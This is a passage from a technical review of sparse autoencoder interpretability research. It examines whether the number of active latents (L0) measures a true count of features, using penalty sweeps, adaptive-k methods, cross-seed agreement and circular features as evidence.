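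A sweep on a real network had a different outcome. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on PatchTST, a small transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use and exchange rates. The sweep covered eight datasets, four forecasting horizons, two dictionary sizes and four values of λ, or 256 SAEs in total. The average L0 for two of the datasets was:

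| Data | Dictionary size | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 128 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 20.5 | 84.1 |
| Electricity | 1,024 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 176.1 |
| Exchange rates | 16 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Exchange rates | 128 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 23.8 | 60.6 |

L0 rose with every reduction of λ on all eight datasets, and it was higher for the larger dictionary at every λ below 0.1. It showed signs of levelling off only in the smallest dictionaries, because they were running out of latents (an L0 of 15.2 means that nearly all 16 are active).

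However, successive values of λ in the sweep differ by a factor of ten, so the plateau from 0.4 to 2 in the earlier example could fit between two of them. Yıldırım also ran the sweep for a different purpose, to check that the usual setting, λ = 0.01, wasn't suppressing real features. Yıldırım took the smooth rise in L0 as a sign that the SAEs were working properly, although it is a bad sign for someone looking for a true count.

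Yıldırım's other tests suggest that many of the extra latents matter little to the network. On weather data, the larger SAEs used between 3 and 6 latents on average at λ = 0.01, and replacing the layer's activation vectors with their reconstructions changed the forecasting error by less than 0.25 percent. At λ = 0.0001, the average rose to 144, but the additional latents could barely improve the forecasts. A researcher could therefore choose λ by its effect on the forecasts, but would again have to decide how much error to accept.

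The evidence is less direct for language models. Gemma Scope includes JumpReLU SAEs with several values of L0 for the same layer, so the penalty affects the count there too. L0 could still plateau somewhere in that range, and ruling this out would require a plot of L0 against λ.

### Matching the length of the activation vector

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, tried to derive the count from the activation vector x itself. They start from Pythagoras's theorem, by which the squared length of x equals the sum of the squared coefficients if the directions are at right angles and have length one. If an SAE's coefficients have a much larger or smaller sum of squares, it must be activating its latents too much or too little.

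Their *top-AFA* rule (short for approximate feature activation) uses this to choose a count for each vector x. It sorts the latents by strength, adds them one at a time, and stops where the length of the coefficient vector is closest to the length of x. For the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, the dictionary {a, b} gives readings of 3 and 4. The strongest latent alone gives a length of 4, and both together give √(16 + 9) = 5, so the rule activates two. If we add the direction c = (0.6, 0.8), its reading is 5, and the rule stops after one latent. The rule needs no k, but its count still depends on the dictionary.

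Lee and colleagues note that when every active feature has a strength of 1, the squared length equals the number of active features. A vector with a squared length of 20 would then have 20 active features. If strengths can vary, the squared length doesn't determine the count, because 20 could come from five features of strength 2 or 80 of strength 0.5.

Real dictionaries have overlapping directions, so Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the error. Let h be the dictionary size and μ the *coherence*, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Then

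‖x‖² / (1 + μ(h − 1)) ≤ ‖z‖² ≤ ‖x‖² / (1 − μ(h − 1)),

where the upper limit exists only if μ(h − 1) is below 1.

That condition can never hold when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, as superposition requires. Then some combination of directions adds up to zero. We can add any multiple of this combination to the coefficients without changing x, so the coefficients can be as large as we like and the upper limit does not exist.

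The lower limit is very weak. Lee and colleagues used 12,288 directions for GPT-2's 768-dimensional vectors. That many directions must have a coherence of at least 0.035, so μ(h − 1) is at least 429, and the theorem guarantees only that the sum of squared coefficients is at least 1/430 of the squared length of x.

If only k latents are active, the same proof works with k in place of h, which improves the bound. But even at the lowest possible coherence, the improved bound gives an upper limit only for k up to 29, and trained dictionaries have much higher coherence. Lee and colleagues found that the coherence of public SAEs often exceeds a theoretical value that would be about 0.5 for the sizes above. At a coherence of 0.5, the improved bound gives an upper limit only for one or two active latents.

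The approximation's error may still be much smaller than the bound. If the active directions were random, positive and negative overlaps would mostly cancel, and in 768 dimensions the two squared lengths would typically differ by only about 5 percent. The larger problem is that many different counts can satisfy the rule. For example, an encoder can reach a squared length of 100 with four coefficients of 5 or with 100 coefficients of 1.

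What the encoder learns depends on training, where Lee and colleagues add the term (‖z‖ − ‖x‖)² to the loss. The term has a weight, which they set to 1/32 because other SAE researchers commonly use that value for additional loss terms. Changing it had a large effect on L0 in GPT-2:

| Weight | L0, layer 6 | L0, layer 7 | L0, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 315 | 1,534 | 1,579 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 1,930 | 1,973 |
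| 1/32 | 2,037 | 2,067 | 2,104 |
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 2,384 | 2,419 |

In layers 7 and 8, L0 is much more stable than in the time-series sweep, changing by a factor of only about 1.5 when the weight changes eightfold. But these L0 values are far too high for a sparse description. The vectors have 768 entries, so by Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of 2,000 latents with positive coefficients can be rewritten exactly using at most 768 of them. In layer 6, top-AFA at the recommended weight had almost the same error (0.000164) as a BatchTopK SAE with half as many active latents (0.000165).

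Top-AFA's lowest count in the table, 315 active latents in layer 6, came with an error of 0.132, twice that of a TopK SAE with only 32. The coefficients may have had about the right total length, but they described the vector poorly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on tuning this weight and that they don't know why other values work worse.

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) later compared several types of SAE trained on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They fixed most of the SAEs at an L0 near 380 but let top-AFA set its own, which averaged 1,184 with a standard deviation of 25 across five training runs. The rule is therefore repeatable when its settings stay the same, although the count again exceeds the number of entries in each vector.

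Top-AFA explained 99.1 percent of the variance in that comparison, against 97.3 percent for BatchTopK and 98.6 percent for JumpReLU. Stępień and colleagues also tested how selectively they could remove a class of images by editing latents. With 20 latents per class, top-AFA scored 0.17 against BatchTopK's 0.45, but with 200 it scored 0.46 against 0.27. One explanation is that top-AFA spreads each class over more latents. The better method depends on how many latents the researcher edits, so the test doesn't favour 1,184 over 380 in general.

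### Counts that vary between tokens

Other methods focus on how the number of active features differs between inputs. This is reasonable because a network could well represent more features for a dense legal clause than for a comma. A method could get these differences right even if its average were wrong.

*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) sets the number of active latents, k, according to how complex the text is. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, sentence structure and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation vector of a passage's last token. A smooth curve converts the predicted rating into a k between 20 and 320. For example, a rating of 3.18 gives 95 latents and a rating of 9.19 gives 298.

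On test passages for Gemma-2-2B, k ranged from 96 to 291 and averaged 214. That average is within the range of 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for a layer of the same model, but the agreement means little because the average depends on the cap on k. When Yao and colleagues raised the cap from 320 to 480 and then to 640, the average rose to 313 and then to 415. In all three cases, the average was about 64 percent of the way from the minimum to the cap, as we would expect if the curve simply converts the same ratings to a larger scale.

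The spread of k also depends on a setting, the steepness of the conversion curve. With a gentle curve, k ranged from 143 to 225, and with a steep one, from 58 to 315. The explained variance stayed between 73.8 and 74.3 percent. If each passage had a definite number of active features, we might expect a wrong spread to worsen the reconstruction more.

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK has lower errors than TopK SAEs at the same average L0, which is some evidence that complex passages benefit from more latents. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because AdaptiveK also differs from TopK in its loss and training stages.

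*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside ratings. It adds a small network that predicts k from the activation vector and trains it together with the SAE. The network predicted the lowest k for simple pictures of one object on a plain background, many of them birds, and the highest for pictures with text or several objects. When the researchers removed content from a complex picture, the predicted k fell. It fell less when they covered the content with black rectangles than when they blurred it or filled in the background, apparently because the rectangles added sharp edges. The prediction therefore depends on more than the number of recognizable things in a picture.

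The person training a SoftSAE still sets a target for the average k. The loss includes a penalty that is close to zero below the target and grows above it, and no vector can have a k more than twice the target. In principle, the average could settle well below the target if further latents were useless. On Gemma-2-2B, the average ended within about 10 percent of every target from 20 to 320.

This is only weak evidence against a true count near 200. Below the target, extra active latents add almost no penalty, so training does little to discourage them even if they only fit noise. But they did reduce the error, with unexplained variance falling from 10.9 percent at a target of 160 to 8.0 percent at 320.

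Mutual Choice SAEs allocate latents across a batch much as BatchTopK does, so the number of active latents for a token is the number above a shared threshold. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation*, which introduced them, describes the average k as a setting chosen in advance. In its GPT-2 experiments, the average was 0.8 percent of the dictionary size, so a dictionary eight times larger had eight times as many active latents by design.

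All three methods let the count vary, but each has a setting that largely determines the average:

| Method and model | Setting | Values | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveK, Gemma-2-2B | Cap on k | 320, 480, 640 | 214, 313, 415 |
| SoftSAE, Gemma-2-2B | Target for the average k | 80, 160, 320 | 74, 153, 302 |
| Mutual Choice, GPT-2 small | 0.8 percent of dictionary size | 3,072 to 24,576 latents | about 25 to 197 |

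Changing the average can also reverse which of two tokens seems to have more features. Suppose one token has 10 coefficients of 1 and another has 100 coefficients of 0.3. With a shared threshold of 0.5, the first token has 10 active latents and the second has none. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises the average, and the first token still has 10 active latents but the second now has 100. Such a reversal is possible unless the coefficients of both tokens have a gap at the same place.

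The SoftSAE examples suggest that such reversals may not be a big problem in practice. The kinds of pictures with the lowest and highest counts were the same at targets of 140 and 260. A stronger test would compare the full ranking of the same pictures at both targets.

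## Agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds and methods

SoftSAE and AdaptiveK still require someone to choose the average number of active features. A researcher might be able to choose it by training the same SAE from several random starting points (*seeds*) at each value of k and keeping the k at which the dictionaries agree best. Every run should find the features themselves at the true k, whereas at a wrong k SAEs learn mixtures of features that may differ from run to run.

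### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 4,051 in another. Researchers therefore compute the cosine between every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other, then look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds it efficiently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the average for the best pairing the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n directions each, it is

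PW-MCC = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over the matched pairs and the maximum over all possible pairings. A value of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and sign of their directions.

Suppose two dictionaries with three latents each have these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

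Matching a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives an average of (0.87 + 0.87 + 0.60)/3 = 0.78, which is the PW-MCC. Matching the closest pair, a₁ and b₁, would leave a₂ with b₂ and lower the average to (0.94 + 0.17 + 0.60)/3 = 0.57.

Many studies instead report the share of latents whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7, here two out of three. Some also let several latents share a match, so a₁ and a₂ would both match b₁. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that allowing shared matches selects almost the same latents as requiring one-to-one matches.

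### Agreement at different values of k

Song and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong k on synthetic vectors with 8 entries, where each vector was the sum of exactly 8 of 40 features. They trained five TopK SAEs with 40 latents at each even k from 2 to 16, and scored each dictionary with a version of PW-MCC that replaces one of the two trained dictionaries with the true one. The score peaked at k = 8 and fell sharply at smaller k but gradually at larger k. They therefore advise anyone unsure of the right k to use perhaps 1.2 to 1.5 times their best guess.

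The peak is at the true count of 8, but the vectors in this test also have eight dimensions. Any eight independent directions can reproduce any such vector if negative coefficients are allowed, so k = 8 would be special whatever the true count was. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, which has 11 active features in 100 dimensions, is better evidence that SAEs recover features best at the true L0.

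Song and colleagues also plotted recovery against k, but not agreement. They expect agreement to peak in the same place because the two scores rose together during training in an easier test, with 3 of 16 features active. But agreement can be lower than recovery. With 160 latents for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 and agreement was 0.77, because several latents matched the same feature about equally well. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. In both cases k was set to its true value of 8, so low agreement doesn't show that k is wrong.

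High agreement doesn't show that k is right, either. Song and colleagues warn that too low a k can produce dictionaries that agree but are incomplete, and they suggest watching for poor reconstruction as a sign of this. But in the earlier example, where f₂ never occurs without f₁, reconstruction can be perfect even when k is too low. If an SAE with two latents and no offset may use only one of them per vector, the only dictionary with zero error is f₁ and f₁ + f₂. Every successful run would find it, and PW-MCC would be 1. If the SAE may use both latents per vector, infinitely many pairs of directions reconstruct the data exactly, including the true pair, so runs could easily disagree. Choosing k by agreement would then give an L0 of 0.8 instead of the true value of 1.2.

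On language models, Song and colleagues tried L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. These gave the highest agreement:

| SAE type | Best L0, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | Best L0, Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.82 | 80 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.77 | 80 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 20 | 0.63 | 80 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 40 | 0.49 | 40 | 0.74 |

For Pythia-160M, agreement was highest at the lowest L0 in the sweep for three of the four types, so it may simply fall as L0 rises. The results for Gemma-2-2B look more like a real peak, but they come from only two seeds. They also conflict with the overlap results for the same layer, where c_dec and the related projection measure put the best L0 for BatchTopK at or near 200 to 250, about three times the L0 at which agreement peaked. Song and colleagues used a dictionary twice as large, which could change the right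 L0, but the change would have to be large to explain the difference.

The best L0 also depends on the SAE type, but not consistently across models. JumpReLU's best L0 was twice TopK's on Pythia and half of TopK's on Gemma. Measured by c_dec, BatchTopK and JumpReLU had only slightly different minima.

### How much separate runs have in common

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) provided early evidence that agreement could be low. It counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent of them. In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42 percent. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents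 in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so they weren't just noise.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. They also found that agreement fell as k or dictionary size increased and rose with longer training.

Later studies also found that agreement declines as k increases. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of k. The share of latents that reappeared in both other runs was 64 percent at k = 64, 56 percent at k = 128 and 3 percent at k = 256. At k = 256, training had partly failed, since only 21 percent of the latents were active often enough to evaluate, but even among those only about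 16 percent reappeared. If agreement peaks at some value of k, that value is below 128 and could be below 64.

We would expect a steady decline in agreement as k rises even if the network had no true number of active features. The data best determine the directions that matter most for reconstruction, and a higher k adds directions that matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most latents fell into two groups, one that reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller one that reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them still damaged the reconstruction much less.

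Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't rule out a true number either. The unstable latents pointed in different directions in each run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data whose true features lay in a low-dimensional subspace. The SAEs found the subspace but not the individual features, even though the data had a definite number of active features. In GPT-2, however, the subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the full space, so they narrow down the possible features only a little.

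### Raising agreement without changing the count

A gauge for L0 should respond mainly to L0. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that agreement on the most important latents can change almost completely while L0 stays nearly the same. They ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the language model's predictions, then checked how many of the top 50 reappeared with another seed. They did this for GPT-2 with a TopK SAE and a Gated SAE, a type that decides separately which latents are active and how strongly. Adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients had these effects:

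| SAE type | L0 before | L0 after | Top 50 shared before | Top 50 shared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 56.8 | 59.9 | 11% | 98% |
| TopK | 64.0 | 63.5 | 6.4% | 94.9% |

Reconstruction error hardly changed for TopK and fell slightly for Gated, so the SAEs didn't gain agreement by describing the vectors less accurately.

The cause is *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vectors. In the layer of GPT-2 that Delisle and Tan studied, they put 97 percent of the variance along a single direction, v. An SAE can represent an amount t of v with one latent along v. It can also use two latents, along (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, where u is any direction at right angles to v. Each then has a coefficient of t/√2, and the u parts cancel. A squared-error loss with a limit of 64 active latents doesn't distinguish between these solutions, and each seed ends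 up with a different one. The coefficients add up to t in the one-latent solution and 1.41t in the two-latent solution, so a penalty on their sum favours the single latent.

The penalty's effect was less simple than this algebra suggests. With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with v rose from 65 to 1,307 per dictionary, but dictionaries trained with different seeds now shared most of these latents.

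This case also undermines L0 as a count of features. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in standard SAEs had directions at least slightly aligned with v. If v carries one feature, most of the latents counted by L0 on those tokens represent parts of that same feature.

The pieces make up only about 1 percent of the latents in use, so fixing them would barely change an average over the whole dictionary, such as PW-MCC. But other changes affect agreement across the dictionary at a fixed k. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, with similar gains at k = 40, 80, 150 and 320. Most latents died during training,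 and Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit came from the smaller working dictionary.

Agreement between runs also rises with longer training. Lim and colleagues labelled latents as stable if they reappeared in every other run and unstable if they reappeared in none. As training increased from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the stable share of the labelled latents rose from 15 to 76 percent, with no change in k.

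Agreement might still identify the right k when everything else is held constant. A penalty might raise agreement at every k without moving the peak. Researchers could test this by repeating the sweep over k with different penalties, dictionary sizes and training lengths. The differences between SAE types in Song and colleagues' sweeps suggest that the peak would move.

### The same count from different latents

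SAEs can also have the same number of active latents without learning the same latents. TopK SAEs with the same k always have matching counts because k sets the number, so SAEs with an L1 penalty are a better test of whether the counts agree.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained L1 SAEs on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five seeds per setting. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from a layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the latent's match from another seed. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. As a control, Li trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activation vectors:

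| Setting | Active latents, five seeds | Active latents, Gaussian noise | Matched pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 layer 6 | 552–554 | not tested | 12% |
| SigLIP layer 11 | 221–225 | 817–822 | 41% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, smaller dictionary | 76–77 | 374–377 | 70% |

The counts hardly varied between seeds, even where only 12 percent of the matched latents did the same thing. They were just as repeatable for the noise, which has no sparse features to count. A repeatable L0 therefore shows only that the same data, penalty and dictionary size lead to the same average number of active latents.

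The comparison with noise is good evidence that the real activations are sparse. For SigLIP, the SAEs used about 820 active latents on noise and 223 on real activations, with a similar share of the variance left unexplained (10.6 and 9.6 percent). Covariance alone therefore can't explain the lower count. This is a stronger control than the evenly spread noise in the BERT study. However, it doesn't establish 223 as the true number, because a different penalty would give a different count.

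### When coefficients must nearly agree

Two SAEs could even have identical dictionaries and still activate different latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this can happen when a dictionary has more than two directions in the same plane, as in the earlier example where 4a + 4b equals a + 5c. They also compared two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with k = 40. The average cosine between matched latents was 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40, which means the SAEs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents.

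Their main theorem gives conditions under which the coefficients must nearly agree. Take the latents that are active on either of two inputs, and let z be any set of coefficients for them. The dictionary D must nearly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

This condition rules out groups of active directions that nearly cancel or duplicate one another. If two SAEs with the same k satisfy it and reconstruct almost all inputs with error at most ε, and the data are varied enough, then their coefficients differ by at most some amount ε_z after reordering the latents and correcting their signs. This bound goes to zero as ε does.

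If a latent's coefficient exceeds ε_z in one SAE, the theorem requires its match to be active in the other. Weaker latents can be active in only one of the two, so the theorem doesn't constrain their number. A hundred extra coefficients of 0.01 raise L0 by 100 but change the distance between two sets of coefficients by only 0.1. So even under the theorem, a definite count requires a gap between real coefficients and negligible ones.

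The theorem also can't determine k, since it assumes the same k for both SAEs. But it does require that the k active coefficients can vary in k independent ways, which may not hold if k is too high. Nelson and colleagues regard violations of this condition as pathological, including cases where an SAE uses k latents to describe fewer than k varying quantities. Such cases could be common, though. Zaher and colleagues estimated that activation vectors in several Gemma layers vary locally in only about 15 to 26 dimensions. If that is right, the guarantee doesn't cover SAEs with 40 or 200 active latents on those layers.

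Dictionaries nearly agree when the data has a true sparse description. On synthetic data with 40 active features out of 4,096, Nelson and colleagues' most elaborate design almost eliminated the error and reached an overlap between active sets of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same design had the lowest error of the four they tested, but its overlap was only 0.375, slightly below that of the ordinary TopK SAE. They attribute most of the shortfall to imperfect training. The overlap would also be low if Pythia's activation vectors had no exact sparse description, and these results are consistent with both explanations.

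### Different SAE types at the same error

If L0 were a property of the network, different types of SAE that reconstruct its activations equally well should use about the same number of active latents. Researchers rarely make this comparison, because they usually fix L0 and compare errors. In one case where the errors were almost the same, at layer 6 of GPT-2, top-AFA used twice as many active latents as BatchTopK.

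Methods also differ in error when compared at equal L0. At k = 40 on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues' elaborate design had an error of 0.148, against 0.166 for TopK. TopK would need a k of roughly 50 to 90 to match it, judging by how quickly error falls with k in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-4. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compared L1 and TopK SAEs with about 9 to 13 active latents on a small synthetic problem and found that TopK's error was about a tenth of L1's. The L1 SAE's error barely fell when its L0 rose from 10.7 to 14.7, so it would probably need far more active latents to match TopK.

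A similar gap appears in dictionaries trained on weights rather than activation vectors. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights that turn a language model's final state into predictions, at many points during training. A single dictionary for all those points used far fewer active latents than separate SAEs for each point, and fitted the weights nearly as well.

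Some of these differences come from inefficient encoders rather than the network, which is a reason to take the lowest L0 at a given error as the best estimate. However, the dictionary with that L0 may not contain the true features, because blending them can reduce the error, as it does in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models.

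## Features that lie on a circle: a count that depends on dictionary size

Most of the examples so far have treated a feature as a single direction with varying strength, but some properties don't fit this pattern naturally. The days of the week come in a cycle, so a network could represent the day as an angle around a circle in a plane. For a feature like this, the number of active latents depends on dictionary size even if the dictionary is ideal and the data contain no noise.

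### One active direction or two

Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and the dictionary has N evenly spaced directions in the same plane, with coefficients that can't be negative. If only one latent may be active, the best choice is the nearest direction, which is at most an angle of π/N away. The SAE misses the part of the vector perpendicular to that direction, so the largest squared error, as a fraction of the vector's squared length, is sin²(π/N). This is 0.146 for N = 8 and 0.0096 for N = 32. If two latents may be active, the directions on either side of a vector can reproduce it exactly for any N of 3 or more.

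With a tolerance of 1 percent, a dictionary with 8 directions therefore needs two active latents for most points, and a dictionary with 32 needs only one. With a tolerance of 0.01 percent, one latent is enough only if the dictionary has at least 315 directions.

A penalty leads to the same dependence. If the circle has radius 1 and each active latent costs λ, an ideal encoder adds a second latent only where this reduces the squared error by more than λ:

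| Directions | Worst error with one active | Average active, λ = 0.05 | Average active, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 32 | 0.0096 | 1 | 1 |

In the earlier example with directions a, b and c, we could defend a and b as the real features because c was useful only for the few vectors along it. Here no pair of directions has that advantage, because the data look the same after any rotation. Knowing the program that generated the data doesn't help either. It picked one angle for each point and recorded the point as two coordinates, so even this synthetic data has no true number of active directions.

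The range of possible counts is wider in higher dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves a bound for a feature whose vectors have length t and fill at least a patch of a sphere in d dimensions. If only k latents may be active, with k below d, keeping every vector's error within a distance ε takes at least

C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C depends on d, k and the size of the patch. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions is enough if coefficients can be negative. For d = 6 and an error of a tenth of the vector's length, the power of t/ε is 100,000 with one active latent, 100 with two and 10 with three. Because C is unknown, these aren't exact dictionary sizes. Still, the same feature could account for anything from one to six active latents, depending on how many directions the dictionary can spare for it.

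### Do networks contain such features?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time. In the reconstructions from three GPT-2 groups, days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

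Mistral also uses its circles. It solved 31 of 49 problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector did.

However, the argument about dictionary size also requires the circle to include points between the days. The same researchers found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the vector towards the next day, which suggested a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very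 rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. In web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together, and subtracting this common shift left seven clusters.

If each weekday is a single point on the circle, seven latents can reproduce all seven points exactly with one active at a time, and an eighth adds nothing. The number of active latents still depends on dictionary size when there are fewer than seven, but it stays at one once each day has its own latent. Weekdays are therefore a weaker example of this dependence than they first seem. Gupta and colleagues point out that a property with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

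The orientation of a curve in an image is continuous. In the image network InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE latents respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained one of their block dictionaries on this network and found a single block that responded to every orientation.

As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution mostly followed a combination of three loops rather than a single circle. A loop that went round once accounted for about 59 percent of the variance, one that went round twice for 18 percent, and one that went round three times for 12 percent. Each loop has its own plane, so a single varying angle takes up about six dimensions. Describing it accurately with a small set of separate directions could take about six active latents.

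### How SAEs cover a circle

Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalized SAEs on points from a circle. As the number of latents increased, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens, each active on a small arc. More latents lower the penalty because, as with GPT-2's massive activations, one latent pointing straight at a vector can reconstruct it with a smaller total coefficient than two latents combined. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

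Such tiling could use up much of a dictionary. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. L0 would then not count many of the rarer features active on a token.

When the length of the vectors varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs instead stopped improving at about 2d latents for a feature in d dimensions, with one latent for each basis direction and one for its opposite. For a circle, that means four latents, usually with two active. Real features may well behave this way, since the circles in GPT-2 also vary in radius.

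The encoder probably explains the difference. A latent in these SAEs switches on when a dot product passes a threshold, and a long vector passes it over a wider range of angles than a short one. The relative error sin²(π/N) doesn't depend on length, so one latent per arc would still describe the data well. A TopK encoder, which compares latents with one another, might learn that solution. If so, the count for the same circle would depend on the type of encoder as well as on dictionary size.

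If a dictionary tiles a circle finely, it should also contain latents that point in nearly the same direction. Neighbours among N evenly spaced directions have a cosine similarity of cos(2π/N), which is above 0.97 once N reaches 26. Some Gemma Scope SAEs do have latents with neighbours that close. But when Michaud and colleagues checked these latents in one SAE, all the close neighbours were inactive across more than 250 million tokens. That SAE therefore doesn't seem to tile any circle finely. It could still tile one coarsely, because the cosine similarity between neighbours is only 0.71 when N = 8.

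*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied coarser coverage in Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained five types of SAE with target sparsities of 64, 128 and 256, and kept those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For properties such as colour, temperature and year, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the variation each set could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the property occupied.

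Many of the latents covered overlapping ranges of the property, rather than forming a compact basis or dividing it into separate pieces. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so were active for every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. A single year can therefore activate several latents, and the number of active latents doesn't match the number of properties, which is one, or the number of dimensions that property has.

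On synthetic data with 48 lines, circles and other shapes, small groups of latents reconstructed each shape best when k was near 4. At lower k, unrelated shapes shared latents, and at higher k, many redundant latents were active. The researchers report this apparently correct k for only one dictionary size, 512 latents, and the circle example gives a reason to expect that it would change with a larger dictionary.

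### The error that remains as dictionaries grow

If SAEs mostly had to cover circles, a larger dictionary would reduce the error a lot at a fixed L0. With one active latent, doubling the number of directions on a circle cuts the squared error to about a quarter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports a very different pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs. The paper splits each SAE's error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation vector and a remainder. As dictionary size grew by orders of magnitude at a fixed L0, the remainder stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and fell somewhat in the other layers examined.

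High-dimensional features could explain this. Under the bound above, the squared error can fall no faster than N^(−2k/(d−k)). Doubling the dictionary would remove at most about 7 percent of the error for a feature in 20 dimensions with one active latent. A larger L0 should reduce the error more, and the remainder did shrink as L0 rose.

Another possibility is that part of the activation vector isn't a sparse sum of features. Engels and colleagues split one SAE's error into a predictable part and a remainder, then trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the remainder left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A better search for the coefficients barely reduced the remainder, so a weak encoder isn't the main cause. If this explanation is right, an L0 of 60 counts features only in the part of the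 vector that a sparse sum can describe.

### Counting families instead of directions

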